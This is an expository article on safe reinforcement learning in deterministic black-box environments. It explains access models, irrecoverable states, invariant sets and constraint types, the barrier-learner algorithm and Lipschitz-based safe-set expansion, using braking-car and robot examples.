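# Safe reinforcement learning when the environment is a deterministic black box

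## The problem: safety when the dynamics can be run but not read

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions by trial and error. At each time step, the agent receives a description of its surroundings (the state), picks an action, and gets back a new state and a numerical reward. Its policy is the rule that turns states into actions. Training changes the policy to make the total reward over an episode, one run from a start state to an end, as large as possible. In Atari 2600 games, for example, joystick movements are the actions, points are the rewards, and an episode often ends when the player loses the last life (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017, *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*).

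Safe reinforcement learning studies how to find a good policy while keeping the system out of states that an engineer has marked as unacceptable. This matters for systems such as robot arms and cars, where an error can do far more harm than in a video game. Ordinary algorithms are badly suited to the task because they learn which states to avoid by entering them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022) point out that algorithms without a model of the environment typically have to commit some violations before they learn to avoid them.

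Control engineers have long had methods for keeping a machine inside a safe region, but most of them start from the machine's equations of motion. Often nobody has usable equations, only a simulator, a console emulator or a neural network that imitates the system and can be run but not analysed. *Model-free Safe Control for Zero-Violation Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, He and Liu) and *Learning to Provably Satisfy High Relative Degree Constraints for Black-Box Systems* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) both study this situation, assuming that the function driving the system can be evaluated but that no formula for it is available. This function, f, takes the state s and the action a and gives the next state, s' = f(s, a). The environment is deterministic if the same action in the same full state always gives the same s'. It is a black box if the method can observe s' by acting or querying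 but has no access to the equations or code behind f.

Take a car that drives at 4 m/s towards a wall. Its brakes slow it by at most 2 m/s², and time steps last 0.1 s. The state is the distance d to the wall together with the speed v, the action is the acceleration a, and d must never fall below zero. As long as the car is moving, f is

d' = d − 0.1v − 0.005a
v' = v + 0.1a

Anyone who can read these two lines can work out the braking distance on paper. A black-box method can only enter values and see the results. For example, if it enters 4 m, 4 m/s and full braking, it gets back 3.61 m and 3.8 m/s.

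### Four kinds of access

How much one can learn from a black box depends on who chooses the states in which to try things.

The weakest form of access is a single run in a real system, where damage such as a wrecked car cannot be undone. Much of reinforcement learning theory assumes that this problem does not arise. Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024) explain in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* that conventional algorithms assume some policy leads from any state to any other, which is false once an agent can do damage it cannot repair. *When to Ask for Help* (2022) studies learning when mistakes can be permanent. In its setting, an agent that enters an irreversible state remains among irreversible states, whatever it does next.

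Being able to restart from a start state is a large improvement. The agent can still only move forward, but after a crash it can begin again. Yin, Thiagarajan and colleagues (2023) call this online access in *Sample Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning via Local Planning*. It permits as many complete test runs as the computing budget allows. Most algorithms use only this kind of access, even when the simulator offers more, as *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also notes.

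With save-and-restore access, one can store the simulator's full state, try some actions, and return to the stored state. The Atari emulator interface in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2012) has commands to save and restore the state, which includes the contents of memory, the registers and the address counters. This is useful for safety because, at 5 m from the wall, one can save, coast for a step, check whether the car can still stop, and go back before choosing an action. Restoring states can also help with ordinary learning. On Deep Sea, a test problem that requires systematic exploration, Yin and colleagues found that many agents solved the task easily when they could return to states they had already seen, but earned zero reward when they could only restart.

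In a deterministic environment with a fixed start state, an agent that can restart but not restore a saved state can still return to any state it has visited by replaying the actions that led there. This has the same effect as saving and restoring the state, but it is slower because returning to step 500 takes 500 steps.

The strongest form of access allows queries of any state-action pair, including states that no run has reached. One can then check what happens at 0.5 m and 4 m/s without driving there, or lay a grid of test points along the edge of the unsafe region. Researchers call this random access or a generative model. But someone has to supply valid states, and as Yin and colleagues observe, it may be unclear which positions and velocities of a robot arm are physically possible, or which images are real frames of a game. Save-and-restore avoids this problem because it returns only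 to states that have already occurred.

Some problems remain hard even with stronger access to the environment. In *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, Krishnamurthy, Li and Sekhari (2025) prove that finding nearly the best policy in a given class can take an intractable number of samples when the environment has very many states, even if the learner can return to any state it has seen.

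The timing of access also matters. A simulated car can be saved and restored during training, but the real car that later runs the policy can't go back and try a different action. Yin and colleagues distinguish their method, which needs the simulator only in training, from tree-search methods, which usually also need it for every decision after training.

### What determinism settles

In a deterministic environment, trying an action once in a given state shows what it will always do there. In a random environment, even 300 trials of an action without a failure show only, with 95% confidence, that its failure rate is below about 1%.

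If the policy is deterministic as well as the environment, one run from a fixed start state shows whether the policy breaks the constraint from that start within the length of the run. Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues use this to check trained game-playing agents in *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021). They create 30 start states per game by letting different numbers of idle steps pass, follow the one possible path from each, and record whether the agent ever enters a state they have labelled unsafe. If the full state ever repeats, most simply because a car is parked, and the policy depends only on that state, the run has entered a loop and the result holds for all time.

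Thomas and colleagues remark in a footnote that determinism makes safety "essentially trivial" when states and actions form a finite table. That is fair if the table is small enough to fill in by trying every state-action pair in a simulator, where mistakes hurt nobody. It does not apply to continuous quantities such as distance and speed, because nearly every pair remains untried however long one tests.

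Determinism gives no knowledge of untried state-action pairs. Suppose the car's policy is to coast until the wall is 4 m away or less and then brake fully. Starting from 10 m at 4 m/s, the car covers 0.4 m per step, reaches 4 m after 15 steps, brakes, and stops exactly at the wall. If it starts 10 cm further back, which seems safer, it is at 4.1 m after 15 steps and coasts for one more, to 3.7 m. It then brakes too late and hits the wall at about 1.1 m/s. The successful run from 10 m established the outcome only for that starting point. Certifying an untried action requires some assumption that relates it to actions that have been tried.

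Many deterministic systems look random in practice, usually because part of their state is hidden. If the car's sensor measures only distance, the same reading and action can lead to different outcomes in the log. After full braking at 4 m, the next reading is 3.61 m if the speed was 4 m/s and 3.91 m if it was 1 m/s. Similarly, a single Atari frame does not show which way a ball is moving, so designers commonly feed the agent several successive frames. The true state of an Atari game is small, which Giacobbe and colleagues give as 128 bytes of memory plus some registers and timers. They also note that, because the games are deterministic, the full history of screens and actions can stand in for this state.

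Some hidden state is harder to notice. According to the *Simulation* page of the manual for MuJoCo, a widely used physics engine, its simulations are deterministic but depend on more than position and velocity. The engine also starts its solver from the previous step's accelerations. If a user restores a saved state without those values, the new run differs slightly from the original, and in many systems the difference grows exponentially until the two runs are unrelated. In Genesis World, another simulator, a saved and reloaded state is by default accurate only to about single precision.

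Other simulators are not deterministic. Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues (2021), in *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification*, repeated identical scenarios in the driving simulator CARLA and saw vehicles and pedestrians stray up to 59 cm from their average path. They argue that rounding is not the cause, because the same program on the same hardware makes the same rounding errors in the same order. They suspect, among other causes, the scheduling of parallel tasks, which can change that order. They could hold the deviation to 1 cm only by keeping the computer's load at or below 75% and ending each run at the first vehicle collision. For the braking car, where 10 cm separates stopping from crashing, a deviation of 59 cm would make any single test run worthless.

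### The point of no return

From 4 m/s, full braking takes 2 s, or 20 steps, and covers v²/(2 × 2) = 4 m. A car moving at that speed 3.9 m from the wall has not yet hit anything or broken a rule. But even if it brakes fully from the first step, it is 6 cm from the wall after 16 steps, still moving at 0.8 m/s, and it hits the wall on the 17th step, while any other choice of actions makes it hit sooner.

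Such a state is irrecoverable, meaning that it satisfies the constraint but every sequence of actions from it leads to a violation. *Value Functions are Control Barrier Functions* (2023) defines a state as k-irrecoverable if the violation must come within k steps. The car at 3.9 m is 17-irrecoverable, but a 16-step test would have detected no violation.

*Q-learning-based Model-free Safety Filter* (Sue, Choudhary and colleagues, 2024) accordingly divides all states into unsafe, irrecoverable and safe regions. An engineer can specify only the unsafe region directly, for example as every position past the wall. The boundary of the irrecoverable region, at 4 m, depends on the brakes, and Thomas and colleagues stress that nobody can mark the irrecoverable states in advance without knowing the dynamics. The unsafe region and f together determine that boundary completely, but in a black box f is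 unknown, which causes most of the difficulty of the subject.

A better choice is an invariant set, a set of states that a given policy never leaves once inside. The states with d ≥ 0 are not invariant, since they include the car at 3.9 m that can no longer stop in time. Zhao and colleagues give this as the reason for protecting only a subset of the states that satisfy the constraint. For the car, the right subset is d ≥ v²/4, with full braking as the policy. Full braking gives d' = d − 0.1v + 0.01 and v' = v − 0.2. Then v'²/4 = v²/4 − 0.1v + 0.01, so d' − v'²/4 = d − v²/4. The spare distance, d − v²/4, therefore stays the same at every step until the car stops, so a car that starts in the set stays in it.

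An invariant set need not be the largest one. The states in which the car is parked also form an invariant set under the policy of staying parked, but an agent confined to them would be safe without being able to do anything useful. The larger set leaves the agent room to act. At 10 m and 4 m/s the car has 6 m to spare, and each step of coasting uses 0.4 m, so the agent can act freely for a while before braking.

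A car that has not yet crashed may already be unable to stop in time, because the brakes change its speed directly but its distance only through speed. Relative degree measures this indirectness as the number of times one must differentiate the constrained quantity before the control input appears. The first derivative of distance is minus speed, which does not contain the input, and the second is minus acceleration, which does, so the relative degree is two. *POLICEd RL* (Bouvier, Nagpal and Mehr, 2024) compares this case with that of a robot whose commands set its velocity directly, for which a position constraint has relative degree one. If such a robot can also halt at once, it has no point of no return in front of a wall, whereas the car does. Compared with coasting, one step of full braking changes the car's next distance by only 1 cm, while the car moves about 40 cm.

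One can usually find the relative degree without seeing inside the black box. For a car, it is enough to know that the pedal controls acceleration. Bouvier and colleagues therefore treat knowing the relative degree as compatible with having no formula for f.

### Never, rarely, or not much on average

"The car must not hit the wall" can mean several things, which Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) sort into three levels in *Safe Learning in Robotics*. Let c be a quantity that is positive when the safety condition is violated. A hard constraint requires c ≤ 0 at every time step. A probabilistic constraint requires c ≤ 0 with probability at least p. At the lowest level, the method only encourages safety, either by penalizing violations or by keeping the expected total cost of an episode below a limit.

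A probabilistic safety guarantee can apply to each time step or to the whole episode. A 99% guarantee for each step allows up to a 20% chance of at least one violation during a 20-step braking manoeuvre. A joint constraint, which covers the whole episode, is much stricter and harder to optimise. Wachi and colleagues describe a common workaround, which is to cap the expected number of violating steps. The chance of any violation is never greater than that number, so the same cap limits it too.

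In a deterministic environment, a deterministic policy that starts from a fixed state either crashes or doesn't, so the true probability of a crash is 0 or 1. A figure of 99% must therefore come from something else, such as a random start state, random choices by the policy, or doubt about a model fitted to limited data. In the last case, the figure measures ignorance of the car rather than its behaviour.

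A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) sets a limit on a policy's expected cost. If a crash costs 1 and the limit is 0.01 per episode, a policy that crashes once in a hundred episodes complies. Since costs cannot be negative, a limit of zero would be a hard constraint (except for events of probability zero), but Zhao and colleagues note that the usual algorithms satisfy their constraint in expectation and cannot ensure that every visited state is safe.

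*A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where one violation is a catastrophe, such as a vehicle collision or a breach of voltage limits in a power system, and soft constraints for exploration in simulation or for mere preferences. It also says that hard constraints need accurate models, while *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) says the main advantage of soft constraints is that they require no explicit model. The black-box case is awkward because the guarantee people most want when a violation would be catastrophic normally depends on knowledge of the dynamics that they lack.

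### Four questions to ask of any method

The word "safe" on a method means little without answers to these:

1. What property does it guarantee?
2. Does the guarantee hold during training, or only for the finished policy?
3. With what certainty does it hold?
4. Under which assumptions?

The second question matters more on a real machine than in a simulator, where a crash during training wastes only computing time. Zhao and colleagues aim for zero violations throughout training, while the guarantee in *POLICEd RL* applies to the trained policy. Results depend most often on the answer to the fourth question. Brunke and colleagues state that safety guarantees can come only from the assumptions and structure in the problem statement.

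The car example shows what an answer looks like. Take the rule "brake fully whenever any other action would leave less than v²/4 of distance". If the car starts with at least that much room, the rule keeps d from falling below zero with certainty, both during and after training. This guarantee assumes that distance and speed are measured correctly and that the brakes deliver 2 m/s². On a wet road where they deliver only 1.5 m/s², the stopping distance from 4 m/s is 5.3 m. At that speed, the rule still counts a car 4.5 m from the wall as safe, but the car would hit the wall at 1.6 m/s even if it braked at once.

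## What cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge

The braking rule keeps the car off the wall only because someone already knows what the brakes do. Suppose instead that the car has two unlabelled pedals, one for full braking and one for full acceleration, and nobody knows which is which. The car is moving at 4 m/s and is exactly 4 m from the wall, so it will crash unless it brakes fully from this step onwards. Pressing either pedal risks a crash because it could be the accelerator, and coasting guarantees one. A better learning algorithm would not help, because nothing it has observed so far shows which pedal is the brake.

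Without prior knowledge, no learner can try an untested action and be certain of not violating the constraint. For any finite record of transitions and any state-action pair (s*, a*) missing from it, there are two deterministic environments, A and B, that both reproduce the record and differ only at that pair. In A, a* is harmless and may lead to the best rewards available, while in B it violates the constraint. Since the record is the same in both, a learner that reaches s* must choose a* with the same probability p in both. If p is above zero, the learner risks a violation in B. If p is zero on this and every later visit, it never discovers that a* is harmless in A.

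In a deterministic environment, trying an action once in a given state shows what it always does there, but that trial may itself violate the safety constraint. The ability to save and restore states helps only if violations inside the simulator do not count.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) describes the "Heaven or Hell" problem, in which one action brings high reward forever, the other brings low reward forever, and the agent cannot tell which is which. *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020) uses a model that matches the true world until some event happens, then predicts zero reward forever. No observation before the event can refute this model, so an agent that plans for the worst case will avoid causing the event or hand the decision to a human mentor.

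Most work on safe exploration starts from the premise that safety cannot be guaranteed without prior knowledge. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) notes that, without further assumptions, an agent cannot know that an action is unsafe before trying it at least once. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call safety without prior knowledge "generally ill-posed".

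A learner that never tries anything new may miss most of the reward, but one that insists on trying everything fares worse. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) proves this for agents that, in every computable environment, eventually act as well as possible from whatever situation they have reached. Such an agent has to keep testing every possibility. If the true environment offers no way of earning near-maximal reward forever, then with probability 1 any given event either happens or becomes permanently out of reach. The agent therefore ends up either destroyed or too incapacitated to destroy itself. It still counts as optimal, because an agent in a trap only has to do as well as possible from inside the trap. The theorem covers agents that cannot exclude any computable environment in advance, so it may not apply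 if an engineer can rule some out.

### Counting violations that do no lasting harm

Crashes do little harm in a simulator, so the question there is how many violations must happen rather than whether any do. Suppose the environment has |S| states and |A| actions, both finite. The learner keeps a list of the state-action pairs that have caused a violation and never takes a listed pair again. If it reaches a state whose actions are all on the list, it stops and restarts. Every violation adds a new pair to the list, so there can be at most |S| × |A| violations, however long training lasts. With 100 distances, 50 speeds and 3 pedal positions, the limit is 15,000 violations.

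This count would also hold in a random environment, where one crash is still enough to list a pair. Determinism makes one harmless trial as conclusive as one crash. The difference is large when a constraint caps the probability of a violation. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (2026) proves that finding an exactly safe policy can take a number of samples proportional to |S||A|/ρ², where ρ is the margin by which the safest policies meet the cap, even with a simulator that answers queries about any pair. Learning a deterministic table completely takes only |S||A| queries, one per pair.

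Methods that limit expected cost can also exceed the limit when they start without a safe policy. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) first spends a number of episodes estimating a safe policy, and each of these episodes can exceed the limit by at most a fixed amount. With high probability, no later episode exceeds it, so the total violation is bounded but not zero.

### The barrier-learner

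A list of crashes does not by itself identify irrecoverable states, where the mistake came earlier than the crash. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, introduced an algorithm that finds them without building a model of the environment. Besides the reward, the environment returns a damage signal D, which is 1 if the step broke the constraint and 0 otherwise. The algorithm works as follows:

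1. Create a table B with one entry for each state-action pair, and set every entry to 0, meaning "presumed safe".
2. In state s, choose an action a whose entry is still 0, and observe the next state s' and the damage D.
3. Replace B(s, a) with B(s, a) + log(1 − D) + max B(s', a'), where the maximum runs over all actions a' in the next state.
4. If every action in s' has the entry −∞, end the episode there, as if damage had already occurred.

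The logarithm is 0 when D = 0 and −∞ when D = 1, so an entry either stays at 0 or drops permanently to −∞. It drops if the step caused damage or led to a state with no safe action left. The −∞ therefore spreads backwards from the damaging step to the decision that made the damage inevitable.

For example, suppose a toy car's state is its distance to a wall, in whole cells, and its speed in cells per step. At each step it moves, then either keeps its speed or brakes by one unit. At 1 cell and speed 2, it overshoots whichever action it takes. Suppose the learner repeatedly reaches this state by coasting from 3 cells at speed 2. The first time, it coasts again and crashes, which marks coasting there. The second time, it brakes and crashes, which marks braking. The third time, it has no unmarked action left, so the algorithm ends the episode without a crash and marks coasting at 3 cells. After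 two crashes, the learner has learned to brake at 3 cells. Braking there correctly keeps its 0, because it brings the car to 1 cell at speed 1, from where it can stop at the wall.

Each visit moves a mark back by only one step, which matters for how long learning takes. Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, bound the expected number of queries needed to find every unsafe pair by

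(lag + 1) × |S||A|/p × ln(|S||A| + 1).

The lag is the longest delay, in steps, between taking an unsafe pair and seeing the damage, and p is the smallest non-zero transition probability, which equals 1 in a deterministic environment. The same formula bounds the expected exposure, which is the expected number of times the learner takes an unsafe pair, whether or not damage follows immediately. Multiplying the expectation by 1 + ln(1/δ) gives a bound that holds with probability 1 − δ.

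The theorem assumes that the learner can query any state-action pair and draws at random from those it has not yet marked. The logarithm comes from the wait for the last few pairs to be drawn. In a deterministic environment, the learner can use fewer queries by querying each pair once, storing the next state, and propagating the marks backward through the stored transitions. This takes exactly |S||A| queries but requires storing a model.

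Castellano and colleagues also compare their safety bound with the number of samples needed to learn a nearly optimal policy, which grows with the square of the desired accuracy and the cube of the effective planning horizon. Neither factor appears in their bound, because deciding whether a state-action pair is safe is a yes-or-no question. But they acknowledge that their approach cannot avoid unsafe events during training.

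The experiments are small. In the 2020 paper, an agent crosses a maze in which touching a wall is a violation, and the shortest route runs through a narrow corridor. Over 1,000 training runs, the barrier-learner reached the goal about as quickly as ordinary Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the long-run reward of each action. Its wall contacts levelled off, while those of Q-learning kept growing. The comparison somewhat favours the barrier-learner, because the Q-learning agent took random actions 10% of the time to explore and could pick moves it had already recorded as infinitely bad. Simply banning those moves would have removed part of the gap in wall contacts.

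In the 2021 paper, a simulated robot moves at 0.5 m/s around an obstacle in a square room. The table has 21 × 21 positions, 8 headings and 8 actions, or 28,224 state-action pairs. With p = 1, the formula gives about 289,000 × (lag + 1) queries. The table was trained for 2 million episodes, and the robot then learned to reach a goal using only actions still marked safe. It reached the goal in all 100 test runs. Q-learning reached it in 49 of 100, both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison leaves out the barrier-learner's 2 million preparatory episodes, so it shows that a finished safety table makes a later task easier, but provides little evidence about the total training needed.

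The robot's position is continuous, and rounding it to the cells of a table can make transitions non-deterministic, because the same action may lead to different cells from two positions in the same cell. One crash from the edge of a cell also rules out the action that caused it for the whole cell. This may be one reason the trained robot kept further from the obstacle than it needed to.

Castellano, Min and Mallada (2024), in *Learning safety critics via a non-contractive binary Bellman operator*, study the corresponding equation for deterministic dynamical systems. Under this equation, a state-action pair is unsafe if it causes failure or leads to a state with no safe action. They prove that, apart from one spurious solution, its solutions describe maximal regions in which the system can avoid failure forever. The equation alone therefore does not determine which states are safe. Marking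 every pair unsafe also satisfies it, since every action then leads to a state with no safe action. The barrier-learner avoids this solution by initially presuming every pair safe and marking a pair unsafe only on evidence.

### Assumptions that allow zero violations

To do without crashes altogether, a method needs something that rules out environment B before the learner tries the action.

A safe starting set consists of state-action pairs already known to be safe. The set alone can't show that any other pair is safe, because every pair outside it is still untried. Methods that expand the set therefore also assume that some untried pairs behave like ones the agent has tried. *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies* (2020) gives the example of a practice tightrope and a real one, on which the same action at the same position moves the agent equally far. The agent can therefore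 learn on the practice rope what an action would do on the real one.

A safe baseline policy has the same limitation under a hard constraint. Following it is safe, but the first departure from it is again an untried action. A baseline is more useful when the constraint limits expected cost. Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-Free RL*, assume a baseline whose expected cost is below the limit by a known margin. The agent can then deviate at random with a small probability, since rare deviations change the expected cost only slightly. With high probability, every exploration policy keeps its expected cost within the limit. They call this zero violation, but a single episode may still contain an accident.

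If similar inputs have similar outcomes, a trial of one input also gives information about similar ones. Vignola and colleagues make this kind of smoothness assumption. They start from an approximate model and assume a known bound on how large and how irregular its error can be. They also assume that at least one policy is safe under every system the bound allows. From these assumptions they derive that, with high probability, the learner stays safe throughout learning, where safety again means a limit on expected cost.

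Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, let the agent ask a mentor what to do instead of trying a dangerous action, and assume that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one. Even so, they prove that in the worst case an agent must either keep asking at a steady rate or face near-certain catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class simple enough to learn by ordinary means, both the rate of questions and the extra risk compared with the mentor go to zero over time. The 2025 paper by Plaut and colleagues extends this to earning reward in environments without resets. Its bound on the shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions, so it weakens quickly as n grows. Ignoring constants, cutting the average shortfall per step to a tenth takes 10^10 steps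 for n = 4 and 10^26 for n = 12.

Training in a simulator avoids the problem, because violations there do no harm. The problem returns when the policy moves to a real machine, because the simulator and the machine may behave differently on a state-action pair that nobody has tried on the machine.

### How little history is enough in continuous control

Recent local history can also be enough. Ray, Nakahira and Kar (2024), in *Sample-Optimal Zero-Violation Safety For Continuous Control*, study systems that move according to

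ẋ = f₀(x) + g(x)u,

where ẋ is the rate of change of the state x, u is the control, f₀ is the unknown drift and g describes how the control pushes the state. A function φ is positive inside the safe region and zero on its boundary.

They first prove that a controller that sees only the current state cannot guarantee zero violations, even if it knows g exactly. Place the system at a boundary point x₀ where the gradient ∇φ is not zero, and let the controller choose any u₀. Since f₀ is unknown, it could be the drift for which f₀(x₀) = −∇φ(x₀) − g(x₀)u₀. Then φ changes at the rate

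∇φ · (f₀ + gu₀) = −‖∇φ‖²,

which is negative, and the state leaves the safe region immediately. This is the two-environments argument again, with the harmful environment tailored to the controller's choice.

Even a very short stretch of recent history removes the obstacle. The velocity just before the present moment equals f₀(x) + g(x)u_last, where u_last is the previous control. Because the state and the drift f₀ change continuously, the drift is nearly the same an instant later. The controller can therefore measure how fast φ is falling under the previous control and change the control enough to make φ rise, without knowing f₀. It must still know the directions in which the control moves the state through g, and the strength of that effect to within known factors.

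In one test, the safe region was the interval from −0.2 to 0.2, and the system started at 0.1999. An ordinary controller would have moved it outside the region in about a millisecond. The method kept the system inside from the start, whereas the adaptive methods in the comparison had to gather data before they could act safely.

The theorem also assumes that the controls can push every state variable independently and with as much force as necessary. These conditions rule out any point of no return. The braking car does not meet them, because its one pedal acts directly on speed but not on distance, and its braking force is limited. The paper's own vehicle simulation does not meet them either, because it has four state variables and only one steering input, with a capped range. The method had no violations in that simulation, but this result does not follow from the theorem.

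The guarantee also holds only in continuous time. A simulator advances in steps, and the last transition gives the drift at the previous state, which may differ from the drift at the current one. Accounting for this difference, even over a single step, requires a bound on how fast the drift can vary.

### What smoothness costs

The usual bound of this kind is a Lipschitz constant L, meaning that inputs a distance r apart give outputs at most Lr apart. Suppose h measures the safety of an input, with h > 0 meaning safe, and the inputs fill a d-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Let L = 10, and suppose every test returns h = 0.1. Each test then shows that inputs up to 0.1/10 = 0.01 away are safe. If distance means the largest difference in any one coordinate, each test covers a small cube 0.02 wide. It takes 50 of these to span each side, so it takes 50^d tests to cover the cube.

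| Dimensions d | Tests needed | Time at a million tests per second |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 125,000 | 0.1 seconds |
| 4 | 6.25 million | 6 seconds |
| 12 | 2.4 × 10^20 | about 8 million years |

The braking car has three dimensions, counting distance, speed and the chosen acceleration. The requirement is stricter with straight-line (Euclidean) distance, under which a regular grid in four dimensions needs 100 million points.

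When every margin is 0.1, no arrangement of fewer than 50^d tests is enough, because the small cubes have to fill the volume. If they leave a gap, some input lies more than 0.01 from every test, and a function with slope 10 can match all the results and still be negative there. With smoothness, the two-environments argument therefore applies only in the gaps between tests. Fewer tests are needed where the margin is larger. A test that returns 0.5 covers a cube 0.1 wide, which in four dimensions has the volume of 625 of the smaller cubes, so a sensible method places most of its tests near the edge of the safe region.

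The calculation also assumes that L is known. If h describes the outcome of a long run, L can be very large, because small differences may grow at every step. Growth of 10% per step multiplies a difference by almost 14,000 over 100 steps. No finite number of queries can establish L for a black box. The steepest slope between tested points gives only a lower bound on L, because h could always drop more steeply somewhere between them.

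## Growing a safe set from observed transitions

Several methods use the smoothness assumption to explore step by step. The agent starts in a small set of states known to be safe, tries only actions that cannot take it out of the set, and uses the results to add more states. It adds a state only if it can get back from there, because a state that is harmless in itself may still have no safe way out.

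### The return requirement

Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety as the ability to return to a home state. An exploration policy is safe at level 0.9 if, when the agent is recalled at a random moment, some return policy would bring it home with a probability of at least 0.9, averaged over the agent's uncertainty about its environment.

The return policy has to be one that the agent can choose with what it knows. Moldovan and Abbeel give the example of two equally likely maps, where the way back is the upper path on one and the lower path on the other. A way back exists on both maps, but an agent that doesn't know which map is right may take the wrong path.

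Deciding whether any policy meets a given safety level is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it efficiently in general. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore impose a stricter condition that can be checked quickly. Every policy that meets this condition is safe, though it also excludes some safe policies.

In their simulation, the restriction made exploration more productive. A Mars rover that could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees explored a 2 km by 1 km area of real terrain for 15,000 steps. It was scored on how much it reduced uncertainty (entropy) about the height of the ground. With ordinary exploration, the rover soon got stuck in a crater and scored 3,214. It scored 7,680 at safety level 0.98 and 35,975 at level 0.70, but at level 1.0 it could not explore at all.

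Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, moved the idea to deterministic environments. Their agent knows where every action leads, but not which places are dangerous. Each state s has an unknown safety value r(s), which must not fall below a threshold h, and the agent can take noisy measurements of it. A state joins the safe set if it passes three tests:

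1. Measurements of other states imply that its safety value is at least h.
2. The agent can reach it in one step from the current safe set.
3. A path back to that set exists, and every state on the path passes test 1.

Test 1 uses a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. After each measurement, it gives every state a predicted value and a standard deviation, which is small near measured states and large far from them. The agent subtracts √β standard deviations from the prediction to get a cautious estimate of r. It then subtracts L times the distance to any state it has not yet cleared, where L is the Lipschitz constant. The agent next measures the state it is least certain about among the safe states that might enlarge the set.

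The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent never enters a state below the threshold. With the same probability, it finds every state it could have reached safely, up to a chosen tolerance, after finitely many measurements. On a 120 by 70 metre patch of Mars, the method explored over 80% of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations without attempting an unsafe slope. A version without the return test soon got stuck, and a version without the safety threshold drove over the edge of a crater.

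This success is weak evidence for the theorem, because the experiment used a much smaller safety margin than the theorem requires. The theorem sets β = 2B + 300γ log³(t/δ) at measurement t, where B limits how irregular r can be and γ is the most information that t measurements can provide. With δ = 0.05, the second term is about 8,000γ at the first measurement. The experiment used β = 2, a value meant to give safety in each iteration rather than over the whole run.

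### Possible outcomes of an untried action

With a black box, an engineer can often mark the dangerous states but usually doesn't know where the actions lead. *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* (Bıyık, Margoliash and colleagues, 2019) addresses this case and gives a safety guarantee that holds with certainty.

The method assumes finite sets of states and actions and an unknown deterministic transition function f. The agent begins in a starting set S₀ and already knows how to move between any two states in it. It also knows two Lipschitz constants, L_s and L_a. Taking the same action in states a distance r apart leads to outcomes at most L_s × r apart, and taking actions a distance r apart in the same state leads to outcomes at most L_a × r apart.

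Suppose the agent once took action a' in state s' and landed in s''. If it now takes action a in state s, it must land within

L_s × distance(s, s') + L_a × distance(a, a')

of s''. This confines the outcome to a ball around s''. Every recorded transition gives such a ball, and the true outcome lies in all of them. Their intersection, written F(s, a), is therefore the set of possible outcomes. New data can shrink it but never enlarge it.

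The expansion operator takes a safe set S and adds every state from which some action is certain to lead into S:

E(S) = S ∪ {s : F(s, a) ⊆ S for some action a}.

The algorithm applies E repeatedly until it adds nothing. The set stays safe by induction. The inductive hypothesis is that the agent can return to S₀ from every state in S. If E adds a state s, some action a leads from s into S whichever state in F(s, a) the agent reaches. The agent can return from there, so it can also return from s. The same action has to work for every possible outcome, which rules out Moldovan and Abbeel's example of the two maps.

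Moldovan and Abbeel also showed that a list of safe states is not enough in general. If each visit to a state carries some risk, a state that is acceptable to visit once may be too risky to visit a hundred times. In a deterministic environment, the return is certain, so repeated visits add no risk and a list is enough.

Bıyık and colleagues define a state as safe if the agent can return from it, so a state that briefly breaks a hard constraint would count as safe if the agent can recover. Letting E add only states that satisfy the constraint prevents this. The induction still holds, and every state on the path back also satisfies the constraint.

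### A robot on muddy ground

In the main example, a robot jumps along a line. From position s, an action a between −12 and 12 takes it to s + a(1 − ψ(s)), where ψ(s) measures how muddy the ground is at s. The ground is firm between −3 and 3, where ψ = 0. Outside this interval, ψ rises steadily to 1 at −9 and 9, where the robot can no longer move. The algorithm has only the starting set [−3, 3], the known transitions inside it, and the constants L_s = 3 and L_a = 1. It does not have the formula for the robot's movement.

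One of the known transitions is f(3, −3) = 0. If the robot takes the same action at 3.5, it starts 0.5 further to the right, so it must land within 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 of 0. The whole interval [−1.5, 1.5] lies in the starting set, so 3.5 is safe, although the robot has never been there. (It would actually land at 0.75.)

The same argument works up to 4, where the possible outcomes exactly fill [−3, 3], and by symmetry down to −4. The safe set is now [−4, 4]. Since outcomes may fall anywhere in this larger set, the argument now admits states up to 4.33, then 4.44, and so on. Without new data, the expansion stops at 4.5, because beyond that point 3(s − 3) is greater than s.

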